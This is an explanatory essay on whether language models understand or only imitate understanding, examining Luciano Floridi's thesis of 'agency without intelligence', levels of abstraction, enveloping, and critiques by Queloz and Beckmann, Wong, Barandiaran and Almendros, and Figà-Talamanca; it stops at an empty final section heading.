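# Do language models understand, or only imitate understanding? Floridi's "agency without intelligence" and related critiques

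## What does it mean to say that a language model understands?

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to answer questions, reason and use tools. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude hold conversations, write computer programs and explain jokes. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree over whether the models understand any of this. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that a language model is a new kind of agent, one that acts successfully without intelligence or understanding. Other scholars think models have some kind of understanding, and much of the disagreement is about what kind.

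A story that psychologists tell small children illustrates the problem. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The children are then asked where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move. A present-day language model gives that answer, usually with the reason.

Psychologists call this a false-belief task because it asks the test-taker to predict what someone will do based on a belief the test-taker knows is false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the design in 1983 to find out at what age children grasp that other people can be wrong. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, put that age at between four and six. The task tests theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and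 predict their behaviour from them. A child who lacks this ability points to the box, where the marble really is, so the answer "basket" is fair evidence that a child grasps belief. The same answer is harder to interpret when it comes from a language model, because the model's training text very probably included the psychologists' stories and their answers.

### How a language model is made and run

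Training begins with a very large collection of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In these layers, an operation called attention lets earlier words change the numbers for later ones. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose numbers may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, but may stop reflecting the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The final layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

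The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "basket" and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average error over the whole collection. Nobody writes in a rule about beliefs, but if keeping track of who saw what helps to predict stories, training can produce weights that do so. It can equally produce weights that use a cruder method to predict the same words.

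A network at this stage continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Engineers therefore train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which human raters judge sample outputs and training shifts the weights towards the kind of output the raters preferred. Many models go through further training, after which they write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that all of this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so the finished model does not contain an unchanged, neutral text-predictor.

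The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling rule picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory in a finished product: what training has compressed into the weights, the text of the current conversation, and outside stores such as logs and databases, from which a program copies material into the conversation. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the surrounding program the "harness" in *Agentic Large Language Models*. A harness can also treat some of the model's output as commands, run a search or a piece of code, and feed the result back as new text. Such tools can make a large difference. Lin reports that on one genomics test, a model with access to genetics databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.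 Anyone making a claim about understanding therefore has to specify which system they mean, because a bare model and the same model with a notes file on what Sally has seen are different systems.

### Four senses of understanding

People who argue about language models use the word "understanding" in at least four senses. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) draws a closely matching division from philosophy, psychology and computer science.

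Functional understanding is the ability to use information appropriately across varied tasks, whatever produces that ability. A high score on one test does not establish it. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements and answers 83% of the questions on a test correctly. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which leaves out air friction, and gets 76%. Yet only EQUATION can answer questions about times missing from the table. A model that had merely stored the famous Sally-Anne story and its answer would resemble LOOK-UP when tested on theory of mind. To find out, a tester would change the names and containers, let Sally watch the move through a window, ask what Anne expects Sally to do, or have the model write Sally a note and see whether it tells her about the box. Consistent success would show that the model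 understands in the functional sense, because anything that imitates an ability perfectly has that ability.

Failing a test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks understanding. Van Duijn and colleagues apply the distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how well that ability shows in a given test. A child may fail a false-belief task because the wording confuses her. Similarly, a model that cannot produce the required answer format may still assign a higher probability to the right ending than to the wrong one.

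In the representational sense, a system understands a situation if it has an internal model of it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires that this model track real regularities, stay coupled to its target and support reliable prediction. For the Sally story, the network would need separate records of where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is, and its answer would have to depend on the record of Sally's belief. The answer "basket" is not enough to show this, because the network could also produce it by naming the first container in the story. Researchers look for such records with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity. They also use causal interventions, changing that activity to see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Van Duijn and colleagues say that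 a network has a world model in a weak sense if the state of the world can be read off its activity. It has one in a strong sense if the internal model is also coherent, has a causal effect on the output and carries over to new situations.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a medical example of such evidence. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt named no disease, but the researchers traced a path from the symptoms to this answer through internal activity that represented preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. When they suppressed that activity, the model's leading suggestion became decreased appetite, which points to a biliary disorder instead. The equivalent finding for Sally would be that suppressing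 the model's record of her belief changes its answer from "basket" to "box".

In the semantic sense, a model only imitates understanding if it produces the right words but those words aren't about anything. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it is about, and a sceptic doubts that "marble" in a model's output connects to marbles at all. Since the story is invented, the general vocabulary needs grounding, including "look for" and "think", rather than a reference to any particular marble. Chen and colleagues treat grounding as a matter of the system's history. Their example is an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Sessions with another patient, Alex B., would have left it in exactly the same internal state, but it has never dealt with her. No test of its present behaviour or workings could separate the two, so anyone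 inclined to say that it understands Alex and not Alex B. is appealing to its past. Evidence that a model semantically understands the Sally story is therefore evidence about its contact with the world. Some philosophers think it is enough that the people who wrote the training text had handled marbles and held beliefs. Others require senses, or an intention to communicate.

Experiential understanding includes a feeling or a point of view. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The daughter can use the word but has not had the experience. Predicting where Sally will look seems to require little experiential understanding. Saying how she feels in front of the empty basket might require more, if a person must have been disappointed to understand disappointment. Evidence is scarcest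 for this kind of understanding. There is no accepted measure of experience, and a model's statement that it feels for Sally is weak evidence, because a network trained on human writing would produce such statements whether or not it felt anything. Chen and colleagues also think it plausible that experience is at most a precondition for understanding. On this view, perhaps only someone who has loved can build the right internal model of love, but the understanding lies in that internal model.

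Whether a model's understanding is genuine or imitation therefore depends on the sense of "understanding". If a model handles every variation of the story, has an internal record of Sally's belief that controls its answers, and has learned from text alone, its understanding is genuine in the functional and representational senses. Whether it understands in the semantic sense depends on one's theory of how words refer, and nobody can currently say whether it understands in the experiential sense. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who dispute whether a system understands anxiety, each using a different kind of evidence: its internal representations, its test results, its training history, and its experience or lack of it. They could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the system understands, because each means something different by the word.

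### Understanding is not intelligence, agency or consciousness

People arguing about whether language models understand often shift to discussing intelligence, agency or consciousness. Intelligence is commonly taken to mean a general ability to solve problems, including unfamiliar ones. Minimal agency requires only that a system be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, while intentional agency requires that it act for reasons, from its own beliefs and goals. Consciousness is having experience at all, and only the experiential sense of understanding requires it.

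Something can have one of these properties without the others. A newborn baby is presumably conscious but understands almost nothing. A model that answers one question about Sally and stops may understand the story functionally while barely acting as an agent. If a harness lets the same model book flights, it acts much more as an agent but understands the story no better. Lin lists confusing competence with agency among the standard misconceptions about language models. Fluent first-person prose leads people to infer beliefs and desires that the performance does not establish. Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat next-token prediction and the lack of a body as proof that a model merely shuffles symbols. Lin thinks current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the human, experiential kind.

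### From the debate of 2022 to the definitions of 2026

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022; journal version 2023), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described the dispute in terms that later authors still use. Until shortly before, they report, AI researchers broadly agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. Face-recognition software, for example, does not know that faces are parts of bodies. Large language models ended that consensus. One camp took fluent conversation and high test scores as signs of real understanding, if not yet at the human level. Its opponents replied that a model trained on text learns the form of language without the meaning. They argued that people know what a tickle is because they have bodies, whereas a model can only connect the word to other words. They attributed the impression that models understand to the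 Eliza effect, the human tendency to credit a machine with understanding when its language seems even slightly humanlike, named after a simple 1960s chatbot. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing, 51% agreed that a model that learns from text alone could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

The most telling evidence for caution in Mitchell and Krakauer's survey concerns BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT came close to human scores on a test of choosing which of two statements fits a given argument. Other researchers then found that certain words, such as "not", helped reveal the right choice. When they removed these cues, BERT did about as well as guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer contrast such shortcuts with human concepts, which they describe as compact mental models of causes that let people predict, explain and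 reason about what would have happened otherwise. They leave open whether language models can understand. Models might be the wrong kind of thing to understand at all, or they might form concepts like human ones. They might also reach the same abilities, or new ones, through enormous numbers of correlations, which Mitchell and Krakauer are willing to consider a new mode of understanding.

Part of Mitchell and Krakauer's survey is now out of date. They judged that the systems of 2022 showed only limited signs of being able to generalise and reason. Three years later, as Keller and Eisenmann note, language models performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A more lasting conceptual problem, which *Understanding Understanding* (2024) pointed out, is that the survey gave no definition of understanding and no way to evaluate it.

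Several works from 2026 address that gap. Chen and colleagues start from the sentence "S understands T" and ask speakers to specify both S and T. S may be language models as a class, one trained model, a model with tools, or a model together with the person who prompts it. T may be English syntax, the meanings of words, or a patient. They do not choose among accounts of understanding because they hold that the useful one depends on the purpose. Performance may be all that matters in a tool, while history and experience may matter in a therapist. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes the disagreement less to evidence than to differing assumptions about what understanding requires. Keller and Eisenmann object to the assumption that a system either has a mental capacity at the human level or lacks it altogether. If capacities come in degrees, a model's failure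 on an altered false-belief story limits what one can claim about its grasp of belief but does not prove that it has none.

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that mirrors the relevant dependencies in the subject matter, is correctly activated by the case, and controls the output. The depth of this understanding grows with the accuracy and generality of the circuitry, and its hold is how reliably the circuitry governs what the model produces. They argue against "deflationists", who want to describe models in purely statistical terms, and they count Floridi among them. To decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis, a doctor has to distinguish pattern-matching that tracks the disease from pattern-matching that tracks the wording of the case. Queloz and Beckmann argue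 that anyone who makes this distinction has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

The argument makes a good case that users of models need the distinction, but it is less clear that the distinction amounts to understanding. A pocket calculator has sound and reliable circuits for addition, but few people would say it understands addition. The definition also requires neither experience nor bodily contact with the world, so a critic can accept everything Queloz and Beckmann report about circuits and still deny that a model understands Sally in the semantic or the experiential sense.

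## What does Floridi mean by agency without intelligence?

Floridi's claim that language models act without intelligence depends on a definition of agency that he and Sanders proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), almost twenty years before ChatGPT. They wanted to know whether software could be a source of good or evil in its own right without first settling whether machines can have minds, so they defined an agent by what an observer can see it do.

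### Three criteria and a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders define an agent as a system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, and autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus. It is adaptable if its interactions with its surroundings can change its transition rules, which determine how it moves from one state to the next. This is a minimal kind of agency because it doesn't require beliefs, desires or feelings.

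The criteria are meant to exclude natural forces. An earthquake has large effects on its surroundings, so a description of effects alone would not distinguish it from a person. Floridi concludes that such a description leaves out too much, since hardly anyone would count an earthquake as an agent.

Whether something meets the criteria depends on which of its features one observes. Floridi and Sanders call a set of observable features a level of abstraction. Floridi illustrates the idea with an overheard conversation about an object that is probably a car. A collector mentions the anti-theft device and the single previous owner, a mechanic mentions the replacement engine and the worn leather, and an economist mentions the price of spare parts. Each describes the same object through different variables, and none is wrong. But according to Floridi, not all descriptions are equally good. Some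 levels explain more or fit the data better, and two people using the same level can compare their descriptions and find that one is mistaken.

Floridi's best example of how much depends on the level of abstraction is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace consists of some 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes one bead for each move it made. For each of those moves, he instead adds one bead of the same colour after a draw and three after a win. Suppose a box holds two red beads and two green ones, so the probability of the red move is 1/2. If Menace plays red and loses, the operator removes one red bead and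 the probability falls to 1/3. After enough games, these adjustments lead Menace to stop losing.

To an observer who watches a single game, Menace is interactive because it responds to its opponent's moves. The board does not determine which move it will make, and Floridi counts this as autonomy. But one game gives the observer no chance to see it learn. Over a whole tournament its play visibly improves, so at that level Menace is also adaptable and qualifies as an agent. An observer who can also look inside the boxes sees a single procedure that never changes: draw a bead, play the move, add or remove beads according to the result. The beads are now part of the machine's state, so what looked like a new rule is the same rule applied to a new state. At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

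### A thermostat, a language model and a model with tools

Floridi and Sanders's criteria apply to language models with little adjustment, although the two were not writing about such models. The table gives the results for three systems, each at more than one level.

| System | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature and heater | Yes | No | No |
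| Thermostat | Heater only | No | Yes | No |
| Language model with fixed weights | One question and its answer | Yes | Yes, by the standard used for Menace | No |
| Language model with fixed weights | A long conversation | Yes | Yes, by the same standard | Yes |
| Language model with fixed weights | The conversation, the weights and the program | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same model in a loop with memory and tools | Its actions over several weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
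| The same model in a loop with memory and tools | Its actions, stored notes, weights and program | Yes | Yes | No |

A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is too cold. It only responds to the temperature, and experience does not change the temperature at which it switches. If the observer cannot see the temperature, however, the heater appears to go on and off by itself, and the thermostat counts as autonomous. Floridi thinks a thermostat could become a full agent if it could regulate its own operating criteria, and he imagines one in a hospital that also monitors how the patients are doing.

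A language model with fixed weights is in much the same position as Menace. Suppose a user explains the rules of an invented card game and corrects the model's first attempt, and the model plays properly from then on. To the user, the model has learned. An engineer who can see the whole system will say that the correction is now part of the text the network works from, but the weights haven't changed. If the user starts a new conversation and the old one hasn't been stored outside the model, the model will make its first mistake again. The model also has little autonomy. A chatbot does nothing until it receives a prompt, although it may then produce hundreds of tokens without further input, and random sampling can produce different replies to the same prompt.

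Autonomy is much easier to see when a harness runs the same model in a loop. A coding agent can work for hours on a single instruction, running tests, reading error messages and choosing what to try next. If it also keeps a file of notes, a mistake on Monday can change how it does a similar job on Friday. A user has good reason to call that adaptation, but an engineer who can see the notes will again say that only the stored state has changed, not the rule.

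Floridi prefers the user's level of abstraction for most commercial software because users cannot read the code. But developers can read it, and for some purposes theirs is the level that matters. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* on this point. It contrasts the user's view with the designer's and sorts agents by whether the table of rules that controls them is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. Users may mistake an agent with an unmodifiable table for a human being, but its designer can tell the difference. The reply concludes that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. A chatbot's fixed weights are close to an unmodifiable table, so on this reasoning the company that trains it is responsible for what it does, however adaptable it seems in conversation.

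### From agents without minds to agents without intelligence

Floridi uses a thought experiment to argue that an observer can ignore mental states. Two hospital attendants, H and W, appear on a security camera. Both monitor patients, adapt their decisions to new information and revise their procedures based on past treatments. H then kills the patient, or W cures her. One attendant is human and the other is artificial, but the camera does not show which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents because both can do good or evil. He thinks whether they meant to do it is a separate question, which becomes relevant when we ask who is morally responsible.

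This argument leaves mental states out of the description without denying that anyone has them, as the human attendant does. So a language model could be an agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense whether it understands everything it reads or nothing. To conclude that the models have agency without intelligence, Floridi needed a separate reason to think that they do not understand.

Floridi began writing about language models in 2020, in a paper with Chiriatti on the nature and limits of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He made a fuller argument a few months after the release of ChatGPT, in a short editorial titled *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023), which cites the GPT-3 paper among several works on how language models fail. The argument runs roughly as follows, though he leaves the second step unstated and the fourth is close to his earlier work with Sanders.

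1. A language model works statistically on the formal structure of text, and not on its meaning.
2. A system that works only on form does not understand the text it processes.
3. Language models nevertheless succeed at tasks that people do by grasping meaning, such as summarising a book.
4. A system that acts successfully and can learn to act better is an agent.
5. Language models are therefore successful agents that understand nothing, and acting successfully no longer requires intelligence.

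Floridi's Latin name for agency without intelligence is *agere sine intelligere*, acting without understanding. He moves freely between intelligence and understanding, and his list of what success no longer requires includes being intelligent, understanding, reflecting and grasping anything at all. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, a sufficiently successful model has some, which is a problem for the thesis. The thesis is easier to defend if intelligence means grasping what things mean. Floridi does not settle on one definition of intelligence. In a 2025 conversation that Public Seminar published in English, he said that at his last count there were more than twenty.

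### The evidence in the editorial

To support the claim that models succeed, Floridi asked ChatGPT to summarise Dante's *Divine Comedy* in 50 words. The summary was too long, and it called the work an epic poem, which Floridi disputes. He still thought it was better than what a mediocre student would have written.

To support his claim that the model understood nothing, Floridi asked it for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. The answer is Laura, which anyone who understands the words can work out from the question. The 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT could not, and Floridi calls its reply "kindly idiotic". He adds that language models make up answers and references when they lack an answer, get obvious facts wrong, miss trivial inferences and struggle with simple mathematics, including the numbers in crochet patterns. He also calls them brittle, meaning that their performance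 collapses suddenly as a task gets harder instead of declining gradually. As an example of the cost, he cites a public demonstration in which Google's chatbot Bard gave incorrect information, after which Google lost over $100 billion in stock value.

These failures are weak support for a claim about understanding, since people who understand family relations also trip over riddles. Floridi did not expect the errors to last. He compares them to zero-day exploits, security holes that work only until someone patches them, and notes that ChatGPT's answer to the Laura question had already changed. His remark about simple mathematics is the most outdated, given the models' later results at the Mathematical Olympiad. This improvement does not weaken the first step of his argument, because he thinks that a model works on form alone however good its answers are. The errors illustrate that step but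 cannot establish it.

Floridi thinks the well-known description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat text without understanding it, is only partly apt. One reason is that it is unfair to parrots, which have an intelligence that AI lacks. The more important reason is that language models restructure their training text into new texts rather than just repeating or juxtaposing parts of it. Floridi compares them instead to the autocomplete function of a search engine, and to the lazy students he used to teach at Oxford, who would take a little from each of a dozen recommended references and hand in something coherent without having understood much. The comparison with students is awkward for his argument, since a student who can combine a dozen sources into a coherent essay has presumably understood some of them. His favourite comparison comes from Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*,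 in which a simple man listens to a lawyer as he would watch a conjuror who stuffs his mouth with tow, a coarse fibre, and then pulls out endless ribbon. Floridi writes that language models likewise take in data and produce what looks to us like information.

Floridi likens a model to a conjuror's trick but still calls it an agent, and he explains why by comparing it with a sea wave. A wave makes a difference to the world, but it can make only that one difference and cannot learn to make a better one. ChatGPT can "learn" (the quotation marks are his), and he attributes its advantage over GPT-3 to reinforcement learning. He places this kind of agency between a wave's and an animal's, and he thinks it is historically new. People have always lived with animals, and for most of history they believed they also lived with gods, angels and ghosts, but they had never dealt with something that improves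 at what it does without being intelligent.

The comparison with the wave restates the adaptability criterion, so it also depends on the level of abstraction. OpenAI applied the reinforcement learning during training, so ChatGPT differs from a wave if the observer follows it through training or from one version to the next. An observer who sees one finished model answer one question has no evidence that it can learn. The claim to novelty also needs some qualification, because Menace was learning to play better in 1961 without any intelligence. The novelty of language models must be in how many different things they can do.

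### Enveloping

If the models have no intelligence, something else has to explain why they succeed. In the editorial, Floridi attributes their success partly to more data, faster computers and better algorithms. Elsewhere he offers a more distinctive explanation, which he calls enveloping. The term comes from robotics, where engineers may arrange the space around a robot so that it can work there. Floridi uses it for any case in which people adapt an environment to a machine's abilities rather than trying to build a machine that can cope with the environment as it is.

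The editor of a Syndicate symposium on Floridi's 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates enveloping with a dishwasher. A robot that washed plates at a sink as a person does would have to look for the dirt, hold each plate firmly and judge how hard to scrub, so it would need good vision and very good hands. A dishwasher needs neither, because its designers moved the job into a closed box with racks that keep the plates where the water jets can reach them. It gets the plates just as clean, but all the intelligence involved belongs to its designers, and someone still has to load it.

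In a passage that Massimo Durante quotes in the same symposium, Floridi describes this as translating difficult tasks into complex ones. He distinguishes difficulty, which is about the skill a task takes, from complexity, which is about the number of computational steps. Tying a shoelace is difficult for a machine even though it takes few steps. Computers handle complexity well, so changing the environment to make a task less difficult helps them, even if the task becomes enormously more complex.

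Games are the extreme case. Floridi explains that the rules of chess generate every legal move, whereas the rules of football only limit what people may do with a ball they could already kick. A program can therefore play chess against itself to produce as much training data as it needs, as AlphaZero did. Floridi predicts that AI will outperform people wherever they can turn an activity into a game with rules like those of chess. In his reply to Durante in the Syndicate symposium, he uses the same distinction to explain why AI systems still struggle in domains whose constraints are natural.

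Floridi applies the same idea to driverless cars, which depend on satellites and painted road lines. He thinks they would fail on an open track in the countryside. Enveloping also worries him, because if a city rebuilt its streets to suit driverless cars, the people who walk their dogs there would have to adapt to the cars.

Enveloping explains how language models write code better than it explains how they hold a conversation. Software is already an environment that people have built for machines. Commands have an exact form, files stay where a program puts them, and a failed test produces an error message. A coding agent therefore works inside an envelope in nearly the same sense as a dishwasher does. Ordinary conversation is much less enclosed. A chat window reduces everything to text, so the model doesn't have to interpret tone of voice, but users can type whatever they like, and the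 things they ask about, such as marriages and legal disputes, haven't been simplified to suit ChatGPT. The explanation for open conversation has to come mainly from the training data and what the network does with them, which is where Floridi and his critics disagree.

### Later versions of the thesis

Floridi returned to the subject in 2025 with an article in *Philosophy & Technology* on the multiple realisability of agency. Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if things with very different make-ups can have it, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch can both keep time. The term suits Floridi's long-held view of agency, since he and Sanders had already allowed that animals, organisations and programs could all be agents.

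In the Public Seminar conversation, from the same year, Floridi uses the dishwasher to make a different point. A visitor who finds clean dishes at his house cannot tell whether he or the machine washed them, but it would be a mistake to infer that the two work in the same way or are the same kind of thing. Similarly, he argues, people and language models can produce equally good texts, and a reader can learn nothing from the texts about the process or the source.

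This is a sound warning against judging by results, but it applies in both directions. The visitor also cannot infer from the clean dishes that nobody washed them by hand. Floridi knows that a dishwasher has no idea what a plate is because he knows how dishwashers work. To conclude that a language model understands nothing, he needs a similar account of how language models work.

Floridi uses an analogy in which a person and an AI system are on opposite sides of a transparent screen, with a million-piece jigsaw puzzle to assemble on it. From the person's side, Raphael's *School of Athens* gradually appears, and it seems obvious that whoever is placing the pieces knows that the blue ones are sky. On the machine's side every piece is white, and the machine tries the shapes against one another, over millions of steps, until they fit. Floridi takes the underlying distinction from the philosopher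 John Searle, who held that computers are "syntactic engines" that combine symbols according to rules or probabilities and have no access to what the symbols mean.

The analogy makes Floridi's view clear, but it assumes the point in dispute, since he stipulates that the pieces are white on the machine's side. Researchers can investigate whether anything inside a language model corresponds to the picture. The preeclampsia experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is the kind of evidence his critics would cite. Floridi could reply that a network might build an excellent substitute for the picture from shapes alone, but that a substitute is still not an understanding of the picture.

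He can say this because he sets a high standard for understanding. In the Public Seminar conversation he grants that dolphins, dogs and birds have a simple kind of semantics, since they use signals that mean something. Human beings also use language to make sense of the world, for example by seeing a place as a jungle rather than a forest or a garden, and to think about times and places other than their own. He calls this semantics in the strong sense, and as far as anyone knows only people have it. A model could answer every question about Sally and her marble, and keep an accurate internal record of what she believes, without meeting that standard. Floridi is therefore mainly denying that models understand in the semantic sense. He does not dispute that their answers are often good, but he would not call that understanding.

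*Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, gives the most general version of his thesis, that AI systems solve problems and act effectively, with serious consequences, but without "any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Floridi proposes that lawyers and regulators stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are. His forthcoming book is titled *Artificial Agency*, which he considers a more accurate name for the whole field, according to the editor of the Syndicate symposium. He does not expect the name "artificial intelligence" to disappear, and compares it to "horsepower", which people still use for engines without expecting to find horses in them.

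By using the word "intention" in the announcement, Floridi commits himself to more than he and Sanders did in their 2004 definition, which said only that an agent need not have intentions. If AI systems have none, a language model that books a flight for someone is only a minimal agent, with no reasons of its own for booking it.

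## Are language models agents, and can agency do without intelligence?

Floridi claims that language models are agents but have no intelligence. Some critics deny that they are agents, and hold that a model does not act even when it books a flight. Others accept that models act, but think that anything that acts so successfully must be intelligent to some degree. Floridi has to answer both groups, and a reply that works against one can weaken his position against the other.

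### Whether a language model acts at all

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, lists Floridi's 2023 editorial among the works that simply assume artificial systems can act. Philosophers of action usually ask what makes a movement an action. Someone who raises a hand to greet a friend is acting, but someone whose hand rises because a magnetic pulse stimulated their brain is not. Wong calls this the problem of action, and points out that it arises only for something we already take to be an agent, such as a healthy adult. With a language model, we first have to ask whether it is an agent at all, which Wong calls the problem of agenthood.

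Researchers can investigate whether a language model is an agent in two ways. In what Wong calls the architectural approach, they study undisputed agents to find out which internal organisation lets them act, then look for something similar in the model. In the behavioural approach, they watch the system and ask whether its behaviour makes sense only as action. The architectural approach may exclude agents that are built differently from us, while the behavioural approach counts too many things as agents, because people see agency even in geometric shapes moving about a screen, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. Wong therefore wants both kinds of evidence, and thinks we would stop calling a system an agent, however well it behaved, if we found that nothing in its architecture could support agency.

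Floridi's 2004 criteria are an answer to the problem of agenthood, so it is a little unfair to say that he assumes the answer. But the criteria are behavioural. Menace, the matchbox machine, meets them over a tournament and stops meeting them once the observer looks inside the boxes. Wong would see that as a reason to withdraw the original verdict, while Floridi holds that both verdicts are correct, each at its own level of abstraction. His reply is consistent, but it makes "language models are agents" a weaker claim than it sounds, because an engineer who describes the same model from the inside can deny it without contradicting him.

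*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) takes the architectural approach and bases its standard for agency on living things. It uses a definition that Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed in 2009, which sets three conditions, and illustrates them with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The first condition is individuality, which means that an agent produces or at least sustains itself, as the bacterium does when its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. The second is normativity, which means that the agent's goals come from its own constitution. The bacterium can die, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks. The third is interactional asymmetry, which means that the agent is the source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A patient who gets exactly what he needs from a nurse does not meet this condition,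 because the nurse is the one acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros think that habits, as well as metabolism, can satisfy these conditions. A person's habits also form a network that keeps itself going, and much of what people do preserves an identity of that kind. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right because she wants to be a good philosopher.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions. People build, power and maintain it, and nothing it writes helps to keep it in existence. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the network's operations or the hardware. Nothing is at stake for the model either, because engineers chose the error that training reduces. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour, since the training text is full of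 human purposes, but they deny that the model has any purpose in producing it.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict on the third condition. A bare model replies to a prompt and then stops. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and needs notes and photographs to act. A harness with memory does something similar for a model. In a loop, the model writes text that steers its own next step. They accept that this makes it more of a source of its behaviour, though still not a genuine agent.

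Barandiaran and Almendros say that models can often find their mistakes when asked to check but never notice them otherwise, and they take this as a sign that models have no norms of their own. This piece of evidence is out of date, because a present-day coding agent runs its own tests, reads the error messages and tries again without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros could fairly reply that engineers trained the agent to treat a failed test as bad, so the norm still belongs to the engineers. But then no improvement in what models can do would answer the objection, which is about where the norms come from.

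Floridi can accept most of this because he never said that models have purposes of their own, but he can still ask why the word "agent" should require them. Barandiaran and Almendros reserve "action" for agents and call what a machine does an "operation", so on their usage a program that sends an email performs an operation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. The choice of word matters in practice if people infer from "agent" that a model cares about what it is doing. Barandiaran and Almendros also worry that loose talk of agents helps companies market their products and hides the responsibility of the people behind them.

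### Octopus tentacles

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, tries to show that Floridi and Sanders's criteria admit something that plainly isn't an agent. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. To bring food to the mouth, a tentacle has to bend at the right point, which is hard for a limb without bones. The nerves in the tentacle seem to solve this problem without the brain. A severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that a tentacle is interactive, because it senses and handles objects; autonomous, because it can start movements without the brain; and adaptive, because it stores patterns of movement that the animal has probably learned.

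Figà-Talamanca nevertheless thinks the tentacle should not be called an agent. Suppose a severed tentacle curled around a piece of food exactly as it did when it was attached. An observer could not say whether it was fetching the food, inspecting it or just twitching, because the movement counts as fetching only as part of what the whole animal does. In his view, neither a tentacle nor an AI system has functional unity, which requires both generating goals and pursuing them. The software in a self-driving car works out routes, but this counts as driving only because somebody wants to go somewhere.

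The evidence that tentacles meet the criteria is thinnest for adaptability. Floridi and Sanders require that interactions change the rules by which the system operates. A tentacle that uses stored patterns behaves flexibly, but it is partly a hypothesis that the octopus learned those patterns and that the tentacle stores them. Even if the tentacle qualifies, Floridi can say that it is an agent at the level of abstraction used to study tentacles, and part of an agent at the level used to study octopuses. Figà-Talamanca anticipates a related reply, that artificial agents are simply a different kind of agent, and asks how far one can stretch a concept before it loses its original meaning. If AI systems lack everything that usually makes something an agent, he would rather use a new word for them. He suggests "scaffold", a part of the environment that people use to think and act with, and which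 in this case responds and changes by itself.

Figà-Talamanca's argument combines two tests that can give different results for long-running agents. The first is whether an observer can make sense of the behaviour without looking at the user. He considers the objection that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of a voyage, and replies that we can still recognise a single sailor's actions as intentional, but cannot do the same for a compass. Someone reading a coding agent's log can see it reproduce a bug, identify a likely file, change it and test the change, and can tell what the agent is doing without knowing who asked for it. In this respect the agent is more like the sailor than the compass. The second test is whether the system generated the goal. The agent usually fails this test, since a person told it to fix the bug.

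### Things that are "up to" an agent

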